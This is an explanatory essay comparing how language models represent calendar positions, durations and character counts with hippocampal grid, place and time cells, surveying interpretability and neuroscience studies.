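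The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The deletion changed only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries, too few to disturb waves to which so many words contribute. An embedding with as many coordinates as words could also reproduce the deleted entries, but one with 1,000 coordinates keeps only the strongest patterns, which include the seasonal ones.

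A smaller experiment supports this account. A matrix of just the 12 months and ten seasonal words, again with the month-to-month entries set to zero, was enough to recover the order of the months. Using the number words "one" to "seventeen" instead of the seasonal words did not recover it, as expected, since number words have no season.

These embeddings place February beside March without direct evidence that the two are associated. This inference is modest and is not used within the embedding, but a list of observed pairs would not contain it.

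### Networks that memorise graphs

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) show that a network can use such inferences. They built graphs in which many separate paths of equal length lead out from one central node. A transformer learned every link in the graph, in both directions. For 75% of the paths, it also learned to name the first node after the centre when given the node at the far end. The researchers then tested it on the same task for the remaining paths, which had appeared in training only as individual links.

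The network succeeded on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy reaching 100% in some cases. This would be surprising if it stored the links as a lookup table, because it would have to trace the path back one link at a time, for as many as ten links, before answering. Without feedback on the intermediate steps, the time needed to learn such a chain of lookups should grow exponentially with the number of lookups.

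Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of nodes on the same path had moved close together, so the network could answer in one step by picking the central node's neighbour that lay closest to the end of the path. They call this geometric memory. When they froze the embeddings so that this arrangement couldn't form, the network failed at the task, which is evidence that it relies on the geometry.

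The same arrangement appeared when the network learned only the links and never had to find a path. Limited capacity doesn't explain it either. On small graphs, networks with frozen embeddings could fit the links as a lookup table, and wide networks found such a table within two steps of training, whereas the geometry took about 100 steps. In a simpler two-layer model, the researchers trace the geometry to the leading eigenvectors of the graph, but they say its origin in transformers remains unexplained.

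The leading eigenvectors describe the graph at long range. If A is the matrix that records which nodes are linked, then A⁶ counts the six-step routes between each pair of nodes. A⁶ has the same eigenvectors as A, with each eigenvalue raised to the sixth power. An eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.53 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.016, so patterns with small eigenvalues nearly disappear over long distances.

### Grid cells as eigenvectors

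A well-known theory of the hippocampus also uses powers of a matrix. The successor representation is a table of expected future visits. For an animal now in place s, the entry for place s′ is the number of times the animal can expect to be in s′ from now on, where a visit t steps ahead counts as γᵗ and γ lies between 0 and 1. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place in one step, the whole table is

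S = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Two places on opposite sides of a wall may be close in a straight line but have a small entry in the table, because the walk between them is long. *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* (2017) uses such an example to show that the table measures similarity by travel time.

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman proposed in 2017 that place cells encode this table and grid cells encode its eigenvectors. The connection with the calendar is easiest to see on a circular track with 12 places, where a rat steps left or right at random. The table depends only on the distance between two places, so its eigenvectors are the same sines and cosines as for the months, with eigenvalues

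1/(1 − γ cos(πn/6))

At γ ≈ 0.947, the table is exactly proportional to the month matrix above, because a random walk and an exponential decay on a ring lead to the same function of distance. This mathematical match is not evidence that brains and word embeddings learn in the same way.

In a square room the eigenvectors become periodic patterns across the floor. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), they reproduce some oddities of real grid cells, such as the distorted lattice in a trapezoidal room, but they have the hexagonal pattern only in hexagonal rooms. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) add in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* that many of the eigenvectors are bands or shapeless blobs, and that clean grids appear only if the simulated animal wanders at random. Real grid cells are much less sensitive to how the animal moves.

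In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) found a way to get hexagons. They simulated an animal wandering through a square arena covered by 625 place cells, all connected to one output neuron. Each connection strengthened when its two cells were active together, which makes the connection weights converge to the leading eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix. The covariance of two place cells depends only on the distance between their firing fields, so the eigenvectors were again waves, and the output neuron's firing fields formed a square lattice.

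Most connections from the hippocampus to the entorhinal cortex are excitatory, so the researchers then allowed only non-negative connections, and the square lattice became hexagonal. Over about 1,500 simulations, the average score for hexagonal structure was 1.07 with the constraint and 0.30 without it.

A simplified calculation shows why. Two waves at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees add up to a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3. Making either pattern non-negative requires adding a constant that raises its lowest points to zero. The hexagonal pattern needs a smaller constant and varies more, so the variation that the learning rule rewards makes up a larger share of its total strength.

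Non-negativity alone did not produce hexagons from place cells with ordinary bell-shaped fields. Hexagons appeared when the inputs also averaged to zero, for example when each place field had a negative ring around its positive centre. This shape, a difference of two Gaussians, favours waves of one intermediate frequency over slower and faster ones.

### What the two derivations share

Karkada and colleagues note that a grid cell's firing pattern looks like a few waves added together. They suggest that learning to predict an animal's next position would create such patterns in either shallow or deep networks. The explanations for word statistics and grid cells both rely on the fact that a matrix whose entries depend only on the separation between two points has waves as eigenvectors. A system that keeps the leading eigenvectors will therefore represent position with waves.

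The strongest waves differ between word associations and grid cells, though. With word associations, the slowest waves are strongest, so the main component of the timeline doesn't complete one cycle. Months form a circle because the calendar itself repeats. Grid cells fire in a pattern that repeats many times across a floor, even though the floor itself doesn't repeat. To get this pattern, Dordek and colleagues needed inputs that suppress the slowest waves.

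Unlike the connections from place cells in Dordek and colleagues' model, the coordinates of a word embedding can be negative. Rotating all the word vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so no particular coordinate has to look like a wave. Requiring non-negative connections removes that freedom and favours hexagonal firing patterns in individual neurons. Dordek and colleagues also start from cells that already signal the animal's position, whereas the word counts come from text in which position is only implicit.

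Neither derivation involves movement, an omission that Dorrell and Whittington consider the main gap in the eigenvector theories of grid cells. Real grid cells come in modules, groups whose lattices have the same orientation and differ only by a shift. If one cell in a module is active and the animal steps north, the same other cell should become active next, wherever the animal is. This arrangement makes path integration easy but is an inefficient way to encode position alone, because if one cell responds identically at two places, so does every other cell in the module. Non-negative eigenvectors produce lattices rotated by up to 30 degrees relative to one another, and their axes line up only when the model must also perform path integration.

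### The dispute over grid cells in trained networks

Sorscher and colleagues combined these ingredients by training a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next. The network received a simulated animal's velocity and had to predict place-cell activity. It developed one module of hexagonal grid cells with aligned axes. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022) that such results depend on the designer's choices and so reveal little about why the brain has grid cells. The network was trained to predict place cells with difference-of-Gaussians tuning curves, and many targets that are more realistic don't produce grids.

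Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and Schaeffer and colleagues responded twice more. Under Sorscher and colleagues' theory, grid cells should appear only when the targets favour an intermediate frequency, so the theory predicts failures with other targets. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that the brain meets the condition.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have proposed their own model, dismiss the complaint about finely tuned parameters because the brain might use the right ones. They take the choice of place cells more seriously, because recorded place cells fit a plain Gaussian better than a difference of Gaussians, and they know of no evidence for the required link between place cells and grid cells. They still conclude that networks robustly learn grid cells when the networks have to integrate movement and encode position with low, non-negative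 activity, though the exact conditions remain unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues developed one of the more successful models of this kind, which has several modules.

It's also unclear what the grid cells do in these networks. Standard recurrent networks that path-integrate can track position without their grid cells, and cells with band-like firing patterns seem to do the calculation. A unit can therefore fire like a grid cell without being needed to track position. In the leading mechanistic models of the brain, however, grid cells are essential to the calculation.

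### Is a map made from word statistics less of a map?

A representation can be a map even if it comes from statistics. *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells* (Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott, 2007) describes a model that develops place cells, head direction cells or cells that respond to a particular view from simulated visual input alone. Which type develops depends only on how the simulated animal moves. The successor representation also comes from the statistics of movement. If either theory is roughly right, the hippocampal map is a product of statistics too, although the brain may have much of the circuitry before it gathers any statistics.

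Under this theory, a successful probe proves less, because any model that captures which words appear together should have smooth, linearly decodable coordinates, even if it has no machinery for reasoning. The theory makes the existence of Llama-2's map unsurprising, but it doesn't explain why Llama-2 places cities so much more accurately than earlier models did. Karkada and colleagues treat how networks use this geometry as a separate research problem.

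The graph experiments show that a network can use geometry learned from local links to answer a question about two nodes it never saw together. But those graphs are artificial, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results of similar tests in natural language as mixed.

The statistical account suggests a more specific version of the test that Davis proposed for Llama-2. If the map comes from associations in text, it should misplace cities that writers often mention together for reasons other than distance, much as the world wars distort the timeline. A model that uses the map should misjudge the distances between those cities in the same way.

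## Dates and durations in language models, time cells and mental timelines

Word statistics can account for the circle of months and the curve of years in a language model, and linear probes recover the dates of people and events from Llama-2. These are all calendar positions, such as 1969 for the first Moon landing. Time cells in the hippocampus track elapsed time, or how long ago an episode began. A third quantity is typical duration, such as how long a flight from London to New York takes. A system can have one of these without the others, as a stopwatch shows elapsed time but not the year.

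### Time cells

To test whether the hippocampus tracks time, researchers have to keep the animal in one place. Pastalkova and colleagues did this in 2008 by having rats run in a wheel between trips through a maze. While a rat ran, its surroundings stayed the same, but neurons in its hippocampus fired one after another, each at its own moment in the run. The sequence depended on whether the rat was about to turn left or right, and it did not appear when the task required no memory.

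In 2011 MacDonald, Eichenbaum and colleagues described similar neurons, which they called time cells, in rats that waited about ten seconds between an object and an odour. When the researchers changed the length of the wait, many of the cells fired at different times, much as place cells remap in a new room. A rat running in a wheel also covers distance, so a cell's firing might depend on distance rather than time. In 2013 Kraus and colleagues varied the speed of a treadmill and found that some cells followed time more closely, some followed distance, and many responded to both.

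The evidence in humans comes from epilepsy patients with electrodes implanted for treatment. In 2020, Umbach and colleagues reported time cells in patients who studied lists of words and then recalled them. The activity of these cells predicted how closely the patients' recall followed the order in which they had studied the words. In 2023, Schonhaut and colleagues reported recordings from ten patients playing a virtual navigation game. When the patients switched from searching for objects to retrieving them, the time cells changed their firing but the place cells did not. These results are correlations between firing and time, so, like a successful probe, they show that the information is present.

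### The Weber-Fechner law

Time cells that fire late in an interval fire for longer, and there are fewer of them. This resembles an old finding about perception. According to Weber's law, the smallest change people can notice in a quantity I is a fixed fraction of it:

ΔI = kI

Fechner treated each just-noticeable change as one step of sensation S. Adding up the steps from a starting value I₀ gives a logarithm:

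S = (1/k) ln(I/I₀)

Suppose someone can only just tell 10 seconds from 11. Then k is 0.1, and the same person can only just tell 60 seconds from 66. There are about seven such steps between 10 and 20 seconds, and the same number between 60 and 120.

The law predicts that a time cell's firing field widens in proportion to the time at which the cell peaks. If a cell that peaks at 2 seconds fires for 1 second, one that peaks at 16 seconds should fire for 8. The law also predicts that as many cells peak between 1 and 2 seconds as between 8 and 16. Cao and colleagues tested both predictions on rodent recordings in 2022. Fields can look wider than they are if a cell fires earlier on some trials and later on others, so they estimated that variation separately. The fields still widened linearly with time, and the cells' peak times were spread evenly along a logarithmic axis.

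### How people judge dates

Researchers have recorded time cells over seconds and minutes, not decades. For longer spans, psychologists study the mental timeline, an imagined line along which people order events. In 2009, Arzy, Adi-Japha and Blanke asked volunteers to imagine themselves at a particular time and decide whether events came before or after it. Response times depended on the logarithm of the distance between the imagined time and the event. In 2016, Gauthier and van Wassenhove found that people answered faster about events further from the date they were imagining, and more slowly when that date was not the present.

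Brain imaging does not link these judgements to time cells. In 2015 Peer and colleagues scanned people while they judged which of two places, events or acquaintances was closer to them. The three kinds of judgement activated neighbouring and partly overlapping regions, mostly in the parietal lobe and along the midline of the frontal lobe. In the same year Nielson and colleagues showed people photographs that their phones had taken automatically over a month. Activity patterns in the left hippocampus differed more between moments that were further apart in time or in space.

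### A reference point near the present

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, looked for the same compression in language models. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes a million ratings per model. They then tested which of three formulas best predicted the ratings. One was the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, and another was the number of digits that have to change to turn one year into the other. The third applies the Weber-Fechner law to distance from a reference year R. For years i and j on the same side of R, it is

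d(i, j) = |ln|R − i| − ln|R − j||

For years on opposite sides, the two logarithms are added. The table works this out for R = 2025.

| Years | Gap | Predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 and 2015 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 1815 and 1825 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 1625 and 1825 | 200 | 0.69 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 20 | 4.61 |
| 2024 and 2026 | 2 | 0 |

Under the formula, a ten-year gap near the present is as large as a two-century gap further back. In the last row, the formula wrongly gives a distance of zero between 2024 and 2026, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

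The third formula fitted best for most models, and the pattern was clearer in larger ones. However, Li and colleagues fixed R at 2025 because fitting it to the data generally gave results they could not interpret. Separately, they looked for the years that each model distinguished most sharply from neighbouring years. This gave a relatively clear year for only five models, ranging from 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B to 2024 for GPT-4o. These results support a reference point somewhere in the recent past, but not a shared sense of the present.

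The researchers also looked for neurons that responded more strongly to "Year: 1-8-7-4" than to "Number: 1-8-7-4". In the larger models, the average activity of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the reference year and rose roughly logarithmically on either side. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B, a logarithmic curve explained 76% of the variation across past years. Li and colleagues compare this with logarithmic coding in biological neurons. Time cells work differently, because each has its own preferred moment and together they cover the interval, whereas this average rises with distance from one year. The researchers did not change these neurons' activity, so the study doesn't show whether the neurons affect the ratings.

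### Could the compression come from text?

There is more writing about recent years than about distant ones, and that alone could produce the compression. Suppose the amount of text that distinguishes one year from the next falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years before the present. If the distance between two dates depends on how much distinguishing text lies between them, then for dates a and b years ago it is

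∫ (1/t) dt = ln(b/a)

with the integral running from a to b. This is the same logarithm as in the formula for years on one side of the reference, and it comes entirely from how the text is distributed.

Li and colleagues found some evidence for this in vectors for the same thousand years from three text-embedding models. Years in the distant past and in the future cluster together, and future years are especially similar to one another, probably because texts describe few events in them. The 12 language models also rated pairs of future years as more similar than pairs of past years. The Weber-Fechner formula can't explain this asymmetry, since it puts 2035 and 2045 as far apart as 2005 and 2015. Scarcity of text explains it easily, and the formula based only on the size of the numbers explains part of it, since it makes a ten-year gap at the start of the range about 1.6 times as large as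 one at the end.

A frequency account also predicts a reference point somewhat before the end of the training data, because people keep writing about each year after it ends. The estimates from 2010 to 2024 fit this prediction, but they are too rough to be strong evidence. A better test would be to train models on text with the same number of facts about every year and see whether the compression disappears. People also know more about recent years, so the human mental timeline may have a similar explanation. Frequency can't explain the compression in time cells, because a rat on a treadmill has no more exposure to the third second of a run than to the tenth.

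### Dates broken into tokens

A model has to recover a year from its tokens before it can place the year on a timeline. Many models split 2034 into four digits, and Gemma 3 also splits Oktoba, the Hausa name for October, into three pieces. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) compared how this splitting and the way models represent years affect temporal reasoning. The team wrote 15,000 questions in English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa on date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events.

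The study scored how badly each model's tokens broke up a date, and used the R² of a linear probe to measure how well calendar values lay along a line in the activations. In English and Chinese, models with a higher R² were more accurate, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75. In Hausa that correlation was only 0.10, but the correlation between how badly dates were broken up and accuracy on date arithmetic was −0.97. In a regression on 285,000 answers, broken-up dates predicted errors in Arabic and Hausa, while a higher R² predicted success in the other three languages.

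Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations and that only two languages represent all those with little training text. Their scores also suggest that splitting dates into pieces can't be the main reason models do worse in Hausa, because in every model they list, ordinary English dates are more broken up than Hausa ones. A likelier explanation is that English has about a thousand times as much text in the web collection they cite. Finding that a model represents years neatly along a line also doesn't show that it uses the line to calculate, since better models may have both better representations and better arithmetic.

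### Calendar arithmetic with weekdays and months

Interventions on weekdays and months give stronger evidence that models use calendar position. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and found weekdays and months arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about as many as it would by guessing, so a model can have well-formed circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

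To test whether the other two models use the circle, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to place day number α at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

If Monday is day 0, it is at (1, 0) on the circle and Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). The researchers replaced Monday's coordinates with Thursday's in the activation for "Monday" and set everything else there to its average across the prompts, so that no other copy of the day could supply the answer. If the model uses the circle, its answer to "Two days from Monday" should move from Wednesday towards Saturday. In early layers, this intervention shifted the output almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. Moving the point elsewhere in the plane showed that in Mistral the angle determines the day.

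The experiment shows that the models get the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add two days by rotating around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary addition instead. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. The researchers located the part of the activation that carries the result and copied it between prompts. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114. Across such tests, the model gave the predicted sum, with or without the extra hundred, more than 60% of the time.

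The copied result also differs between sums of 9 and 21, though both mean September, so at this stage the model is not working on a circle of 12. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18 that also add hours, weekdays and plain numbers. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, a circle of months or weekdays appears only from about layer 22. The errors also fit this account, since most occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December", and a system that used rotation would handle those questions as easily as any others. Rotation would have resembled the leading models of head direction cells, in which a bump of activity moves around a ring as the animal turns.

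The circle of weekdays doesn't represent time within the day either. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" move the activation slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous ring. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift but found that irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" move the activation about as far. Clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

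Gupta and colleagues also ran prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between early and late times, changed it by one to two hours. The model therefore uses separate codes for the day and the hour. They conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle, but note that this may not apply to continuous concepts such as colour.

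### How long things take

To study how language models represent durations, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short descriptions of events lasting from one day to four years. For each candidate shape, such as a line or a circle, they calculated how far apart the durations should be and looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced those distances. They report that durations are spaced logarithmically, so the step from one day to two is as large as the step from one year to two. Across their tasks about time, adding noise along the recovered shapes made answers worse, while the same noise in random directions had little effect.

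Those prompts state how long each event lasts, so they don't test whether a model has stored how long a flight usually takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) tests related knowledge by asking models how long their own tasks will take. It includes pairs of tasks chosen so that the more complicated-looking one is not necessarily slower. Models picked the slower task in these pairs no more often than chance, and sometimes less often. They seem to base their estimates on how difficult a task looks.

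Telling a model how much time has passed doesn't help much. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) examined whether agents, models that act through software tools, agree with people about when to use a tool as time passes. Adding a note such as "2 minutes passed" to each message left agreement unchanged for most of the 18 models and raised it by at most 4% for the rest. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, also notes that access to timestamps is not enough. These failures are in how models use durations, so they could occur even with a perfect clock.

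### Is there anything like elapsed time?

A transformer has no access to the seconds that pass while it runs. If a slow computer and a fast one process the same prompt, the activations are the same apart from rounding. Between messages, the network does not run. Time cells, by contrast, keep firing in sequence while a rat's surroundings stay the same.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, propose that models can estimate time from the number of tokens, since the two are proportional when tokens are generated at a constant speed. The researchers showed six models pairs of chatbot responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. Accuracy ranged from 67% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 92% for QwQ-32B. But the researchers had told the models that both responses came from the same system at a constant speed, so the models only had to pick the longer text. When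 the researchers supplied token counts along with timestamps that contradicted them, Qwen-2.5-7B followed the timestamps 13% of the time, compared with 99% for QwQ-32B. A person could do these tasks equally well a year later, because they only require reasoning about a written record.

The closest counterpart to a time cell comes from Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*. They built documents that switched between English and German every three sentences and between two topics every four. From the activation at the end of each sentence, a linear probe could predict how many sentences had passed since the last switch. Across ten models, accuracy was 84–96% for language and 40–53% for topic, where guessing gives 33%. The probes still worked when the researchers left out sentences where a switch had just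 happened, so they were not just detecting the switch. In longer documents, where the count could take up to 51 values, the probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true count.

Unlike a representation of a year, the count restarts at each event and grows as the text continues. But it differs from time cells in how it varies with context. In Schonhaut's patients, different time cells were active in different tasks, whereas a single plane in activation space recovered 78.5% of the models' signal across six types of event. Nobody has shown that the count has units that respond most strongly at particular moments, with fields that widen for later moments, although a model that counts characters in a line of text does have features of that kind.

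It is also unclear whether the models use the count. Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted activations from the value for one sentence since the last language switch to the value for two, and checked whether the model's preference for English or German changed. The shift had no consistent effect, though unaltered models do respond to where they are in the schedule. The test covered one change at one layer, so the models might use the count elsewhere. They may also not need the count, because attention can reach back to the sentence where the language changed, whereas a rat running in a wheel can't look back at the moment it started.

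Even if a model uses such a count, it may be a count of tokens, sentences or something else. Kraus and colleagues separated time from distance by changing the speed of the treadmill. An experimenter could similarly vary sentence length to separate a count of tokens from a count of sentences, then add phrases such as "three hours later" to test whether the count ever follows the time described in the text.

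## Counting characters in a line of text with features that resemble place cells

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict the next token in such a text, a language model has to predict where each line ends, which depends on how many characters the line already holds. Its input includes neither this count nor the lengths of the tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, keeps and uses the count. It restarts at each line break, like the count of sentences since a change of language. But here the researchers showed that the model relies on the count, and found features that respond at particular positions, much as place cells do.

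### Does "aluminum" fit on the line?

In the study's main example, a line holds at most 50 characters, and the current line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets both cases right.

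To decide whether to break a line, the model needs the current character count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word, which it has not yet produced. The text doesn't include the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier line breaks, each of which shows only that the word before it fitted and the word after it did not.

For broader tests, the researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

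### Ten features along a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the character count along a curve rather than as a single number along one direction, even though a linear probe recovers the count from the model's early activations with an R² of 0.985.

They searched for features with a crosscoder, a type of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers. Out of 10 million features, they found ten whose activity rose and fell smoothly with the character count. At the word "called", for example, two of them are active, one that responds from about 35 to 55 characters and another that responds from about 45 to 65. Features for later positions cover wider ranges.

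The researchers also averaged the activations themselves for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variance among these averages, which form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions. The ten features together cover this curve, each responding to a stretch that overlaps with its neighbours', and the relative activity of two or three neighbouring features indicates a position between them. The probe succeeds because some weighted sum of the curve's coordinates increases almost linearly with the count, much as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase.

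A single direction would be a poor way to store the count. If neighbouring counts must be a distance δ apart to be distinguishable from noise, the vector for 150 would have to be 150δ long. Transformers rescale activations to a standard length before most steps, which would squeeze the large counts together. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would keep them apart but use 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 140, so a counting error of one character would do as much harm as an error of a hundred.

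In only six dimensions, the curve keeps the representations of neighbouring counts similar and those of distant counts distinct. It ripples for the same reason as the curves that word statistics produce.

### From token lengths to a line break

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the counting. Each head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The attention remaining on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has so far.

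One head makes this switch after about four tokens. Before the switch, its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. Once the head pays no attention to the newline, the line must be about eight tokens long, so the output favours a count near 40. The head raises this count if the recent tokens are longer than average and lowers it if they are shorter. Other heads switch at different points. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve. Five heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from both layers reach 0.97.

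The activation at each newline represents the length of the line before it, on a similar curve. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

To sense the end of the line, the model compares the count i with the width k, using what the researchers call boundary heads. In the activations, the curves for count and width point in largely different directions, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. A boundary head's query and key matrices rotate them until they nearly coincide, but with an offset ε, so that count i lines up with width i + ε. If the curves were plain circles, with each extra character a turn through a small angle ω, the match between query and key would be

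cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The match is greatest when ε characters remain, whatever the width. With ε = 8, a count of 42 best matches a width of 50, and a count of 92 best matches a width of 100. If the count and the width each lay along a single direction, the match would be proportional to their product, i × k, which grows with both and so has no peak near the end of the line.

A single boundary head can't determine how many characters remain, because its response is similar on either side of its peak. One of Haiku's heads, for instance, can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output distinguishes all the values. These heads measure the distance between two positions, which the studies of Llama-2's world map did not show Llama-2 doing.

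Late in the network, the representations of the number of characters remaining in the line, r, and the length of the next word, ℓ, vary in nearly perpendicular directions. This lets a flat boundary separate the cases where the line should break, ℓ > r, from those where it shouldn't. On real text, a boundary calculated from average activations identified line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers think the model must do something more complicated for words that span several tokens.

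### Changing the count

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the curve's main dimensions from one early layer. Predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline, but not otherwise, so the edit did not disrupt the model in general.

They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt. If μ_c is the average activation for count c, the edit replaces an activation a with

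a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers changed the character count c in three early layers, with a matching edit at the previous token. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they edited only the six dimensions of the curve. Replacing a later representation of the number of characters remaining also controlled the prediction. The account predicts both effects, though the researchers report them only for this prompt.

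They also found text that disrupts the count. In listings of code changes, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, and some of the counting heads attend to it there. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

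### Other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same representation in openly available models. GPT-2 models predicted 12–20% of line breaks correctly, compared with 64% for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 78% for Gemma 2 9B. The largest GPT-2 is bigger than that Pythia model, so the difference probably comes from the training text. Probes recovered the character count from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B with an R² of 0.79 to 0.87, though in later layers than in Claude. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma also contained features that peak at particular positions. T-Tech did not test whether the models use the count or these features.

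Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, did test it in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three main dimensions of the curve made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little effect. The researchers then trained the model to bring its curve closer to a perfect helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Llama needs the curve to break lines well, but most of the improvement came from other changes during training.

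A similar mechanism tracks other lengths. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a set number of words. They found three attention heads that respond at overlapping distances from the end. The heads' queries and keys lie on curves that line up, as they do in Claude. The same heads respond near the ends of DNA sequences, table cells and tweets.

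In another experiment, they gave the model several random strings of equal length. When they replaced the activations at the ends of the earlier strings with activations from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. Two of these three researchers also worked on the Claude study, so the results from T-Tech and from Todd and colleagues support that study more independently.

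### How close is the comparison with place cells?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the ten count features to place cells on a straight track. They compare a second set of features, which respond to the number of characters remaining, to boundary cells. Boundary cells are neurons that fire when an animal is a particular distance from an edge such as a wall. The researchers say the analogies are not perfect.

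The count features and place cells are both tuned to a limited range of positions. In how their ranges widen, the features resemble time cells at least as much, since time cells' fields widen as the Weber-Fechner law predicts. Like time cells, the features also measure from a recurring starting point. But they count characters, not tokens, because the counting heads correct for token length. If each token is one step of the model's time, the features track distance rather than time, like some of the cells that Kraus and colleagues recorded on the treadmill.

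The count features change much less across lines of different widths than place cells do in a new environment, though this comparison is only a rough test of remapping. Of three features that respond at roughly 20 to 45 characters, one is active at every width, one responds more strongly in long lines, and one responds most strongly near the end of the line. Width therefore affects how strongly some features respond, but the researchers do not report features responding at new positions. They took these measurements on rewrapped prose, so the features might change more in other kinds of text.

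The model's features also respond to a change in line width differently from place fields, which move about half as far as the walls when a rat's box is stretched. Most of the count features stay at the same distance from the start of the line, while the boundary features stay at the same distance from its end.

A line of text has only one dimension. The study's closest analogue to two-dimensional space is a set of features for tables, which Gurnee and colleagues tested on 20 synthetic examples. Some of these features respond to a particular row and others to a particular column. A feature for the third column responds in that column whatever the row, unlike a place cell in an open room, which fires in one region. The researchers do not report features for individual table cells.

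Movement also differs, because a rat can reach the same spot from several directions, while a model always reaches a position in a line from the left. Adding up token lengths resembles path integration along a track, with each token as a step. However, the attention heads estimate the count afresh at each token, from the newline and the recent tokens, instead of updating a running total.

Place cells are also single neurons, whereas the count features are directions that the crosscoder learned. Crosscoders and sparse autoencoders are trained to use only a few features at a time, which could create local tuning by cutting a smooth curve into pieces. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) used autoencoders with 4, 8 or 24 features to represent a circle. The features divided it into arcs, although a circle has no natural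 divisions.

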